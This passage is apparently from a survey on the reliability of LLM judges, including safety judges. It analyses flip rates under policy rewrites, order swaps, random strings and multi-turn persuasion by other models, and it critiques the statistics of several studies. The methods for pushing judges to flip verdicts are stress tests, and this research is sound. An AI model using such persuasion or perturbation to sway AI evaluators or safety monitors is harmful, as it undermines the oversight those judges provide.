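| Judge | Strict to lenient | Equivalent rewrites | Largest single equivalent rewrite |
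|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.5% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 52.7% | −0.8% | 0.0% |

Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek all respond to wording more than they should, but they respond far more to a large change in meaning. Gemini, the worst case, changed more than four times as many verdicts when the policy's strictness changed as after an equivalent rewrite. The ratio is about nine for Claude and about nineteen for DeepSeek.

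A narrower version of the claim has better support. The near-equivalent rewrites, which change the meaning only slightly, had effects similar in size to those of the equivalent ones. DeepSeek changed more verdicts when exceptions moved to the front than when "must not" became "should avoid", so nobody could have told from the flip rates alone which rewrite had weakened the policy. But a slight change in meaning should perhaps alter few verdicts, and annotators found no change in meaning in 30% of the near-equivalent rewrites.

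The direction of the verdict changes is more informative than their size. Describing safe behaviour first moved GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini towards safe verdicts by more than chance would explain. Adding irrelevant version numbers and review notes to the policy changed 43 verdicts across the four smaller judges, 35 of them from safe to unsafe. The extra text may have made the policy look more formal and therefore stricter.

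### Flips on clear cases

The paper's other headline figure is the share of verdict flips that were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. This share ranged from 18% to 43% and depends heavily on which cases a judge received.

Suppose a judge's flips fall evenly over all cases and all five rewrites. Three of the five rewrites are equivalent, so the expected share is

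(clear cases / all cases with a clear or ambiguous label) × 3/5

Half of GPT-5.4-mini's sample was clear cases, which gives 30%. Claude's and DeepSeek's samples had two clear cases for every ambiguous one, as GPT-5.6-sol's apparently did, and Gemini's had three.

| Judge | Expected if flips fall evenly | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40% | 31% |
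| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40% | 43% |

Four of the five judges had less than the even share of their flips on clear cases with equivalent rewrites, and DeepSeek had slightly more. Most of the gap between Gemini's 29% and GPT-5.4-mini's 18% comes from the mix of cases.

This also explains why GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips even though 31% of its flips were unreasonable. The excess flip rate subtracts random changes, while the share of unreasonable flips includes them. GPT-5.6-sol changed about 5.5% of its verdicts after equivalent rewrites and 6.3% between identical runs. Its flips could all be random, and many would still fall on clear cases because those made up most of its sample. Random verdicts on clear cases are a fault, but rewriting the policy did not cause them.

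Measuring excess flips separately on clear and ambiguous cases avoids both problems. For equivalent rewrites, the excess flip rates on clear cases were 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, leaving out Gemini's malformed output. All four are reliably above zero. On ambiguous cases, the first three judges had rates of 3.8%, 4.0% and 3.3%, hardly different from their rates on clear cases. The clear-case results are better evidence for the paper's point than the larger percentages, because they show that rewording affects verdicts even where the strictness of the standard makes no difference to the human label.

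A flip on a clear case can correct a mistake rather than introduce one. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request, but the judge wrongly calls this unsafe in all three runs. Moving an exception in the policy changes the verdict to safe, which is correct.

In another example, an agent copies material from a public health website into a blog post. Both human labels are "safe", and DeepSeek agreed under the base policy and after the syntax rewrite. When the policy was reworded with synonyms or listed its exceptions first, DeepSeek answered "unsafe", noting that the source reserved copyright and set conditions for reuse. The inconsistency is a fault, but the objection has some merit, so this supposedly clear case may be less clear than it seems.

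### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine three of these measures into a Policy Invariance Score, on which 1 is perfect:

score = 1 − S × (0.4E + 0.3W + 0.3U)

E is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, W is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go the wrong way, and U is the share of unreasonable flips. S is a scaling constant set to 5. Negative values of E and negative scores count as zero.

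| Judge | Lost to E | Lost to W | Lost to U | Score with S = 5 | Score with S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

Although E has the largest weight, U determines most of the score because its values are much larger. U accounts for about three quarters of Gemini's loss and nearly all of the other judges' losses. The score therefore depends on the mix of cases, as U does. A judge that responded perfectly to the policy except for random flips spread evenly over all cases would score 0.55 on GPT-5.4-mini's sample, 0.40 on Claude's and 0.33 on Gemini's.

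Changing the weights can change the ranking. If only equivalent rewrites counted, GPT-5.6-sol would move from second place to first, and DeepSeek would rise from last to just ahead of Claude. When the researchers tried 2,000 random sets of weights on the original four judges, GPT-5.4-mini came first under nearly every set. This is unsurprising, since it had the lowest E and U of the four. The exercise doesn't test whether those inputs are comparable.

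The scaling constant S changes how bad the judges look. It can't reverse the order of two judges, though a large enough value would leave several tied at zero. In the paper, a score of 0.8 or more counts as robust and a score below 0.4 as unreliable, and the researchers chose S = 5 so that the worst result would be close to zero. That result is Gemini's 0.03, which counts malformed output as flips. With S = 1 it would be about 0.80, and all five judges would count as robust. The paper's claim that judges differ by a factor of more than 20 compares 0.70 with 0.03, so it also depends on S.

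Gemini comes last if malformed output counts as flips. When that output is left out, Gemini's 0.41 is well above DeepSeek's 0.28, although the paper says Gemini is the least invariant judge in both cases.

The score also only partly enforces the two-sided test. W does not depend on how many verdicts change, so a judge that ignored the policy on 199 of 200 cases and changed one verdict in the right direction would receive no penalty from W. If a judge's verdicts never change, W and U are both zero divided by zero, so the score is undefined.

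### What held up on repetition

Weng and colleagues later reran the four smaller judges with the same policy. DeepSeek's U fell from 43% to 29%, and its score rose from 0.28 to 0.48. Gemini's excess flip rate for syntax, the highest in the original results, fell from 10.4% to 2.1%. The providers may have updated the models between the runs.

A second safety policy, organised around ASSEBench's own risk categories, changed the judges' ranking further. GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess flip rate of the four to the highest, at 6.1%, while Claude's fell to 0.5%. DeepSeek, last under the first policy, had the highest score at 0.66. Switching from strict to lenient again changed many verdicts, all in the expected direction.

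DeepSeek's sensitivity to the position of exceptions was more consistent across tests than any ranking. Moving exceptions to the front produced an excess flip rate of 9.5% when the researchers repeated the test, 7.2% under the second policy and 4.1% on a third benchmark. A developer who uses DeepSeek as a judge could keep exceptions in the same place in the policy so that verdicts stay comparable across cases. The developer would still need labels to find out which position gives more accurate verdicts.

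The single score hides findings like this one, so the paper also proposes a Judge Card that lists the results for each rewrite and the three components separately. The card also records the policy, the model version, the test date and the number of unusable outputs. Because the results varied so much between policies and between runs, a card is informative only about the policy and model version it names.

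## Averaging verdicts over orders and wordings

If order or wording affects a judge's verdicts, the developer can keep the prompt fixed, which makes the verdicts comparable but doesn't remove the effect from any of them. The alternative is an averaged judge, which combines the model's results from several versions of the prompt. Unlike training for invariance, averaging doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires at least one extra call per item.

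### Why two orders are enough

Log-odds are a convenient scale for this. A probability p has log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and positive above it.

Let s(a, b) be the judge's log-odds for a when a comes first. When b comes first, s(b, a) is the log-odds for b, so the log-odds for a are −s(b, a). Now define

q = ½[s(a, b) − s(b, a)]

r = ½[s(a, b) + s(b, a)]

These add up to s(a, b). Exchanging a and b reverses the sign of q and leaves r unchanged, so q is a preference between the answers and r is a preference for the first position. The log-odds for a are therefore q + r when a comes first and q − r when it comes second. Their average is

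½[(q + r) + (q − r)] = q

Averaging cancels the position effect exactly, however large it is. The effect can also differ from pair to pair, unlike the bias that PriDe corrects. If the first answer always has the letter A, r includes any preference for that letter, so averaging removes that preference too.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who assumes the same order bias r for every pair doesn't have to run every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares a with b, b with c, and c with a, always seeing the first-named answer first. If each preference is a difference between two quality scores, the preferences cancel around the loop, and the three log-odds add up to 3r. This saves calls to the judge, but it works only if the bias is the same for every pair.

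### Combining log-odds or combining verdicts

Many developers combine finished verdicts instead. Under the MT-Bench rule, an answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used this rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The rule can turn a real preference into a tie.

Suppose a judge with no position effect would choose summary a over summary b 69% of the time, so q = 0.8. The table adds the position effects that Zhang and colleagues estimated for three judges, which are −0.22, −1.14 and −4.70 on the same scale as q. The last column applies when each call returns the more likely answer.

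| Position effect of | a chosen when first | a chosen when second | Averaged log-odds | Averaged probabilities | Combined verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 74% | 69% | 69% | a wins |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 87% | 69% | 65% | Tie |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 2% | over 99% | 69% | 51% | Tie |

For GPT-4o-mini, the log-odds for a are 0.8 − 1.14 = −0.34 in one order and 0.8 + 1.14 = 1.94 in the other. Their average is 0.8, the original preference. The verdict is b in the first order and a in the second, so the rule records a tie.

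Cai and colleagues prove that averaging the probabilities always gives the same winner as averaging the log-odds, but a position effect pulls the averaged probability towards 50%. Averaging the probabilities is still often the practical choice. If a developer estimates probabilities from ten runs and the judge picks a every time, the log-odds are infinite, while the probability is 100%. Developers who read probabilities directly need to do so at the point where the judge gives its verdict, because the forced first-token readings that Villuri and colleagues studied exaggerated the position effect.

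### What the full distribution adds

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much information is lost by keeping only the judges' final verdicts. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all now old. They scored one point for picking the correct winner and half a point for a tie.

Llama-3.1-8B judged pairs of answers from RewardBench in both orders, writing out its reasoning before choosing either answer or a tie. It scored 56.7% when the researchers took a verdict from each order and combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged its verdict probabilities across the two orders and then took a single verdict. The same change raised GPT-4o's score only from 88.1% to 88.4%, presumably because the order seldom changed its verdicts.

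The preference that remains after averaging isn't always informative. When Prometheus-2-7B chose between two answers without reasoning, it scored 43.0% on MT-Bench with combined verdicts but only 33.4% with averaged distributions. Its slight preferences were mostly wrong, and combining verdicts had turned them into ties.

Picking a winner from the averaged distribution also discards the judge's uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265 even as accuracy improved, because a wrong winner adds four times as much error as a tie. Keeping the average as a number gave an error of 0.222. Developers who need to know how far to trust each verdict should therefore keep the average.

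The same idea applies to scores. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 6 with probability 40% and a 7 with probability 60%, and gives another a 7 with probability 60% and an 8 with probability 40%. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, but their mean scores are 6.6 and 7.4. Across scoring and comparison tasks, with and without reasoning, the mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

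When judges score answers, most of the mean's advantage over the most likely score comes from breaking ties. With scores from 1 to 9 and no reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. The means picked the right answer in 72% and 69% of those ties, which accounts for about 3.7 points of GPT-4o's 4.0-point gain in accuracy and 6.7 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 7.1-point gain.

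Reasoning narrowed the distributions, and with mean scores, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Once a judge has written an argument for one response, it will give that response nearly all the probability, even if a fresh run might have argued for the other. Developers who want a reasoning judge's full distribution therefore need to run it several times in each order.

### Biases that move with the answer

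Averaging over orders removes only bias tied to an answer's position. A judge's preference for long answers applies in either position, so it remains in q.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, model the log-odds of choosing a, when a comes first, as

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's taste for elaboration, and κ is the position effect. Swapping identifies κ. It can't separate c from quality, and neither can any other set of comparisons between the same answers.

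Suppose a terse answer has quality 1.0, an elaborate one has quality 0.6, and the judge adds 0.7 for elaboration. The elaborate answer then leads 1.3 to 1.0. A judge that adds nothing for elaboration would give the same verdicts if the elaborate answer's quality were 1.3. When Xu and colleagues fitted the model to 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fit equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A "debiased" score from such a model therefore reflects the developer's assumption about quality.

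GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content every time, although it penalised obvious padding. The most capable judges in the study did not show this bias.

The developer needs outside information to separate taste from quality. It can come from a few trusted labels, or from a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, which keep θ fixed while x changes. The second method is an invariance test on length, and it works only if the two versions are equal in quality.

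Other biases also remain after swapping the order of the responses. Lukassen and colleagues averaged probabilities over both orders to remove position bias, which they found in all their typed decision models but in none of their 2026 language-model judges. Both kinds of judge still penalized responses with an emotional tone or a fake citation, even when those responses were better.

### What perfect consistency conceals

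The averaged judge passes the swap test by construction, because the same two calls go into the result whichever answer comes first. A judge that always picks the first answer becomes perfectly consistent after averaging, because every pair comes out as a tie.

Gondara and colleagues provide a less extreme case. They had three judges compare 500 candidate answers with reference answers in both orders, on a scale from −2 to +2, and split the results into the equivalents of q and r. Averaging makes all three judges equally consistent, but the remaining preferences differed in quality. Their correlation with the gaps between GPT-4's scores for the same answers was 0.44 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.37 for Qwen3.5-9B and only 0.10 for Nemotron-3-Nano. This comparison distinguishes the judges where swap consistency can't, although GPT-4's scores are themselves a model's opinion.

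Combining verdicts can also leave few decisive ones. Zhang and colleagues swapped the order of the summaries in 1,000 pairs. With Claude-Haiku-4.5 as the judge, at most 92 of those pairs can have a winner under the MT-Bench rule.

If unresolved pairs count as half a win, they pull the overall result towards 50%. When a share u of pairs is unresolved and a chatbot wins a share w of the rest,

reported win rate = (1 − u)w + u/2

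If each unresolved pair counts as half a win, a chatbot that wins 70% of the resolved pairs gets a win rate of 68% from a judge that leaves 10% of pairs unresolved, and 58% from a judge that leaves 60% unresolved. Gondara and colleagues scored pairs this way, so they compared win rates only when they came from the same judge.

### Wordings have no complete set

Two answers can be shown in only two orders, so a developer can run both. There is no limit to the ways an instruction can be worded, so averaging over a sample of wordings reduces the effect of wording without removing it.

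Let μ be the judge's average log-odds for an item over all acceptable wordings, and τ² the variance of individual wordings around μ. If the developer draws k wordings independently, the variance of their average is

τ² / k

If each of the k wordings gets one call, randomness between runs adds σ²/k to the variance of the average, where σ² is the variance between runs of one wording. Averaging over five wordings reduces the standard deviation to 45% of its value for a single wording, and halving it again takes twenty wordings. Averaging does not correct an error in μ itself.

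The formula assumes independence, which is doubtful when one model writes every paraphrase from the same original prompt. If the correlation between wordings is ρ, the variance due to wording is

τ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the errors from different wordings have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, averaging over five wordings leaves 44% of the variance of a single verdict, compared with 20% if the errors were uncorrelated. Adding more wordings can't bring it below 30%. The average converges to the typical verdict for that family of paraphrases, which might differ for another family.

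For scoring rubrics, averaging over a few orders may be enough. A five-level rubric has 120 possible orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared ten balanced orders, in which every score appeared in every position twice, with ten random orders and with ten runs of the usual order. The balanced orders correlated better with human scores than the repeated order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for judges with a strong position bias. Random orders were statistically indistinguishable from balanced ones in 10 of the 12. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. These shares are close to those expected from τ²/k, under which three and five independent draws remove 74% and 89% of the variance that ten would remove.

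### The Prompt Lottery experiments

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) studied rewording on a larger scale. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, judged 33 combinations of dataset and task at a temperature near zero. Each task had its original instructions and four paraphrases by Claude 3 Opus.

The researchers checked the paraphrases more thoroughly than *JudgeSense* did. People reviewed them, and an automated measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.93 out of 1. Three annotators also rated whether the instructions in each pair required the same task. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high but short of equivalence. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". The researchers suggest that the longer phrase may subtly raise the standard, in which case some changed verdicts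 are justified.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa. The judges scored 0.89 across five runs of identical prompts. Across different wordings, their score fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, although its main table averages 0.40. Ten human annotators, who rated 650 items under the same varied instructions, reached 0.80, but the researchers normalised the human figures to a scale from 0 to 1. If they rescaled kappa's usual range of −1 to 1, the ordinary value would be 0.60, which is still well above the judges' agreement across wordings.

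Randomness could do as much damage as rewording. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement between runs of identical prompts was only 0.39.

To see whether wording changes which model wins, the researchers ranked four models under all five wordings, using 100 samples per task. The share of rank positions that differed between wordings was:

| Task | Changed rank positions |
|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue | 0% |
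| Dialogue with assigned personas | 10% |
| Dialogue about set topics | 10% |
| Summary quality | 40% |
| Correctness of answers to factual questions | 43.3% |

On factual questions, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to last. Yet the judges' individual verdicts varied less on correctness than on open-ended dialogue. Most likely, the four models were nearly tied on factual questions, so a few changed scores could reorder them. The gaps between the models' scores would confirm or rule this out. Without knowing those gaps, we can't conclude from the 43.3% figure that wording can overturn a clear lead.

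### What combining the wordings achieved

On three datasets with public human scores, the researchers compared ways of combining the five verdicts. The table gives the correlation with human scores:

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score shared by more than half the wordings | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
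| The same, with the average where no score has a majority | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The researchers recommend requiring a majority verdict, which gives the highest correlations. But this method apparently drops every item without a majority, and on tasks with more than two possible scores, about 41% of items, probably the hard ones, had none. The bottom row includes those items, and there the method beats plain averaging on only one of three datasets. The more reliable result is that averaging improved on the original wording by 0.05 to 0.12.

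Some of that gain may come from making five calls, regardless of how they are worded. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their method with five runs of one prompt. Such a comparison would need a higher temperature, because repeated runs at a temperature near zero would be almost identical.

A small classifier trained to predict whether the first verdict will match the majority can reduce the number of calls. If it predicts a match, the judge stops after one call. This reportedly recovers 86% of the majority decisions with an average of 1.99 calls instead of five.

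That saving looks too high. The classifier recognises 69% of the items that need no further calls, but the calculation uses this figure as the share of all items that stop after one call. On tasks with more than two scores, the first verdict matched the majority only 44% of the time. If we account for that and for the 15% of unstable items that the classifier wrongly lets through, about 39% of items would stop after one call. The average would then be about three calls per item, a saving of 40%.

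### What to publish beside an averaged result

Anyone who publishes an averaged result already has the separate verdicts, so reporting the raw swap rate requires no new data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) combined both orders and reported how often single verdicts were inconsistent on 1,120 pairs. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. A high rate doesn't rule a judge out, since Gemma-3-4B often changes its verdict when the order is swapped yet ranks texts well, but it shows how much the result depends on averaging. For wordings, the equivalent is how often verdicts from single wordings disagree, reported alongside how often repeated runs of the same wording agree.

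When reporting the share of ties, evaluators should separate pairs that the judge called a tie in both orders from pairs on which its verdicts conflicted. A reader may take a declared tie as evidence that two answers are equally good, but a conflict may only mean that the position effect was stronger than the judge's preference.

Averaging over orders and wordings quickly multiplies the number of calls. Judging a pair in both orders under five wordings takes ten calls, and running each combination three times takes thirty. A developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better could use those thirty calls on thirty different pairs, each in random order, and would often learn more.

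## Average failure rates and worst-case search

When a tester runs a judge on several versions of each item, the same results yield two failure rates. The average flip rate is the share of all altered inputs on which the verdict changes. The worst-case flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes under at least one transformation. With n items and k transformations, let f_ij be 1 if transformation j changes the verdict on item i, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

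average flip rate = (1/nk) Σ_i Σ_j f_ij

worst-case flip rate = (1/n) Σ_i max_j f_ij

Suppose ten transformations each change 5% of a judge's verdicts on 100 items. The average flip rate is 5% regardless of which items change. The worst-case rate, which is the share of items that change under at least one transformation, is 5% if the same five items change every time and 50% if each change affects a different item. If flips are independent, an item keeps its verdict through all ten transformations with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the worst-case rate is about 40%.

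The worst-case rate uses the most damaging transformation for each item separately, so it is usually higher than the rate for the single worst transformation, which is 5% here. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses the term differently, for a rate that counts every unusable output as a changed verdict. That paper tests certified rewrites rather than rewrites chosen to cause errors.

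Neither rate depends on whether the verdicts are correct, so *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) counts a judge as robust on an item only if its verdict is correct both before and after the change.

### Worst prompts in 2024

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argued that testers should report the worst result over several wordings of the same prompt. They tested chatbots rather than judges. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each user query, and people checked and revised them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each chatbot's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own.

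Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2% over the eleven versions of each query. Its win rate was 9.4% when counting only the worst version of each query and 54.9% when counting only the best.

That gap is less dramatic than it looks because the lowest of eleven noisy scores will always be low. The model's scores for a single query had a standard deviation of 15.6 points across versions. Eleven random draws from a bell curve with the same mean and spread would have, on average, a minimum of about 4% and a maximum of about 54%. The worst and best figures therefore add little information beyond the standard deviation. A tester would also have to run the original query eleven times to learn how much of the spread comes from wording.

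Cao and colleagues also found that the worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. All three Llama 2 models had the same worst wording on 2% of queries, and both Gemma models had the same one on 13%. By chance, the figures would be about 1% and 9%. If judges behave the same way, a list of troublesome wordings for one judge will be of little use for testing another.

### Measured rates for judges

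Yorke's experiment with GPT-4.1 shows how far a judge's average and worst-case failure rates can differ. Each of the seven alternative sets of instructions changed between 23% and 47% of outcomes, with an average of 35.5%. But the outcome changed for 67.3% of prompts under at least one of the seven sets, and for 6.0% under all of them.

If the flips were independent, those rates would have affected about 96% of prompts. The actual figure is lower because the flips, like those between unchanged reruns, cluster on prompts where the verdict was close. Lukassen and colleagues found the same clustering in typed decision models, where most of their tests mainly changed low-confidence verdicts.

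Some of Yorke's instructions change the task, so the 67.3% is not a worst-case rate for harmless rewording. It also includes random changes, which accumulate with every extra run. Yorke ran the default instructions three times, and two runs disagreed on 21.2% of prompts on average. When one run of three differs from the other two, two of the three comparisons disagree. Up to 21.2 × 3/2 ≈ 32% of prompts therefore had at least one different outcome even though the instructions were identical.

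Yagubyan's results show the same effect over more runs. On the first ten questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts that disagreed with the majority ranged from 0% to 46% per question and averaged 23%. At those rates, ten new runs per question would produce at least one dissenting verdict on about 71% of the questions. If every question had the average rate, the figure would be 93%. Shuffling the answers between runs may have caused some of the disagreement.

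A worst-case rate over ten rewordings therefore needs ten reruns of the unchanged prompt as a baseline. Lukassen and colleagues reran each original prompt once. That is enough for their measure, which averages over up to twelve versions of an item, but it would not be enough for counting items whose verdicts changed under any of the twelve.

Published figures don't always make clear whether they are average or worst-case rates. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* defines "overlap" as the rate of identical judgments, and reports 90% overlap over five identical runs but only 32% over different wordings on yes/no tasks. The 32% can't be the average agreement between pairs of wordings, because at least 40% of the pairs among five yes/no verdicts must match. If it is the share of items on which all five wordings agreed, the worst-case rate was 68%. But then a typical wording would be in the minority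 on at least 14% of items, and the paper reports that the original wording disagreed with the majority on only 5.3%. The overlap figure may include disagreements between models.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) is clearer, though it tests general question answering. It reports both flip rates and the share of paraphrase sets on which a model gives at least two different labels.

The data in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) could supply both average and worst-case failure rates for judges. Five models judged 619 pairs of answers in both orders under three rubrics, so each judge gave six verdicts per pair. Ba, Mancenido and Pan used shifts in the judges' probabilities to flag risky verdicts and did not count flips. A worst-case count over all six conditions would not measure invariance alone, because one rubric changes the criterion by telling the judge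 to reject any response with a material error.

### The size of the search

A worst-case rate can only rise as the tester tries more transformations. How fast it rises depends on how the flips cluster. The next table compares two invented judges, each with an average flip rate of 5%. For the first, every transformation has a 5% chance of changing the verdict on any item. For the second, the verdict changes half the time on a tenth of the items and never changes on the rest.

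| Transformations tried per item | Every item equally vulnerable | A tenth of items vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

For the first judge, 14% and 92% are both correct worst-case rates, so neither means much without the number of transformations tried. If the rate stops rising as transformations are added, as it does for the second judge, the tester has probably found most of the items that this kind of transformation can affect.

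Some searches use the judge's earlier verdicts to choose what to try next, and these can find more flips with the same number of calls. In addition to the number of transformations, a report should therefore give the number of calls per item, how the search chose each new version, when it stopped, and how many versions the tester discarded as invalid.

A short search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a verdict is stable. If ten randomly generated rewrites leave the verdict unchanged, as many as 26% of such rewrites could still plausibly change it, because at that rate ten in a row would leave it unchanged about 5% of the time.

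A tester can't work out the worst-case rate from the average, even knowing the rate for each transformation. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests judges with validated changes to the instructions, the rubric and the texts. In its main demonstration, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 250 conversations from 1 to 10, and a score change of more than one point counted as a flip. The average flip rate was 12.2% across nine kinds of harmless change, compared with 4.0% for unchanged reruns. Reordering the rubric had the highest rate, 15.9%.

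From these figures, the worst-case rate could be from 15.9% to 100%. If flips were independent, it would be about 69%. The tool already records results for each item, so it could report the exact rate without more calls to the judge.

The average failure rate also doesn't show how much scores change. Reordering the rubric lowered one conversation's score from 9.5 to 2.0. Both scores are averages over several calls, so a single odd run is unlikely to explain the drop. A developer who relies on individual scores would want to know about such a case, even if it is rare.

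### False hits

A search for flipped verdicts also finds rewrites that failed to preserve meaning. Suppose a language model produces 1,000 rewrites, and 20 of them (2%) change the meaning and flip the verdict. If 3% of the 980 valid rewrites, or about 29, also flip it, the search finds about 49 flips. About 40% of those flips come from invalid rewrites, even though 98% of all the rewrites were valid.

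In general, if a share b of the rewrites are bad in this way and a share f of the valid ones flip the verdict, then

share of false hits = b / (b + (1 − b)f)

The share of hits that are false is higher for better judges. If only 0.5% of the valid rewrites flipped the verdict, there would be about 5 real hits and 20 false ones, so 80% of the hits would be false.

Bad rewrites distort the worst-case rate much more than the average. If the 1,000 rewrites are ten versions of each of 100 items, the 20 bad ones account for 2 points of the average flip rate. But they could affect 20 different items and raise the worst-case rate by as much as 20 points.

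Checking the rewrites before the search doesn't solve this, because the search picks out the mistakes that the check missed, so the tester has to check the hits again. If a second check catches 90% of the bad rewrites and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, it leaves 2 false hits and about 28 real ones, so the false share falls to about 7%. The checkers shouldn't know which rewrites changed the verdict, so the tester can mix in some that didn't.

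These proportions are realistic. When Cho and colleagues read a sample of violations by hand, only 62% were real faults, and bad transformations were the main cause of the rest. *SANE* requires every test case to pass three validity checks before a failure counts, but a model does the checking, so a search could still turn up invalid cases that the model wrongly accepts.

To rule out random flips, the tester should rerun both the original and the altered input several times for each hit, and keep only the hits where the judge's usual verdict differs between the two.

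Choosing the worst transformation from a list exaggerates its effect in a similar way. If ten transformations each have a true flip rate of 5% and each is tested on 100 items, the highest measured rate will be about 8.6% on average. The tester can correct this by measuring the chosen transformation again on new items.

### Random strings and persuasion

*Jagged Judges*, which Meta published in August 2026, adds a string of 64 random letters and digits to the judge's instructions, inside a tag that marks it as text to ignore. The paper avoids paraphrases because a small change in a policy's wording can change what the policy forbids. A random string can't do that, so every verdict it flips is a fault. However, the test reveals little about how the judge responds to ordinary differences in wording.

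The researchers tested nine models on fourteen tasks, such as detecting unsafe replies and AI-written text. They mostly chose borderline items, which raises the rates. Each item went through ten trials with nothing changed and ten with a different random string each time. In a third test, the researchers swapped the order of two opposing arguments. The table gives the rates of changed verdicts for five of the judges and the average for all nine:

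| Judge | Nothing changed | Random strings | Order swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Average of all nine | 4.9% | 6.8% | 3.7% |

The baseline uses the same number of trials as the random strings, so the comparison is fair. The strings added about 2 points on average but almost nothing for Grok-4.1 Reasoning, so nearly all of its 11.8% is randomness.

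The paper does not make clear whether the first two columns are average or worst-case rates. A worked example divides the number of changed verdicts by the number of trials, which gives an average. But a table caption describes the rate of "any verdict change" across the ten trials, which would be a worst-case rate. For Gemini 3 Flash with random strings, if the rate is an average, between 9.9% and 99% of items changed at least once. If it is a worst-case rate, 9.9% did, and the order swap looks milder partly because it was tried only once per item.

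*Jagged Judges* also tests whether judges give in to persuasion. After the judge gives a verdict, it receives messages that express mild doubt, present counterarguments or claim that experts disagree. These are not invariance tests, because an argument can be a good reason to change a verdict, and a judge that never reconsidered would get a perfect score. On the tasks with gold labels, 37–44% of the changes under scripted challenges moved towards the label. The rest moved away from it, which shows a real weakness, but counting every change as a failure would also penalise the corrections. Mild doubt comes closest to an invariance test because it contains no argument, but it still indicates that somebody may disagree.

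The persuasion results illustrate the effect of the search budget. In the strongest test, three other models each tried to persuade the judge in a separate conversation of up to ten challenges. The paper's figures, weighted by the number of judges in each group, imply that the three persuaders changed about 65%, 51% and 36% of verdicts, an average of 51%. The headline rate is higher, averaging 73% over the fourteen tasks, because it counts an item if any of the three succeeded. The scripted challenges had only one conversation each, so part of the persuaders' advantage comes from having three attempts.

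*Jagged Judges* also gives some guidance on where to search first. Persuasion changed more verdicts on items where the nine judges had initially disagreed. This disagreement predicted the changes better than a single judge's consistency did, either over repeated runs or after an order swap.

### Benchmarking and training

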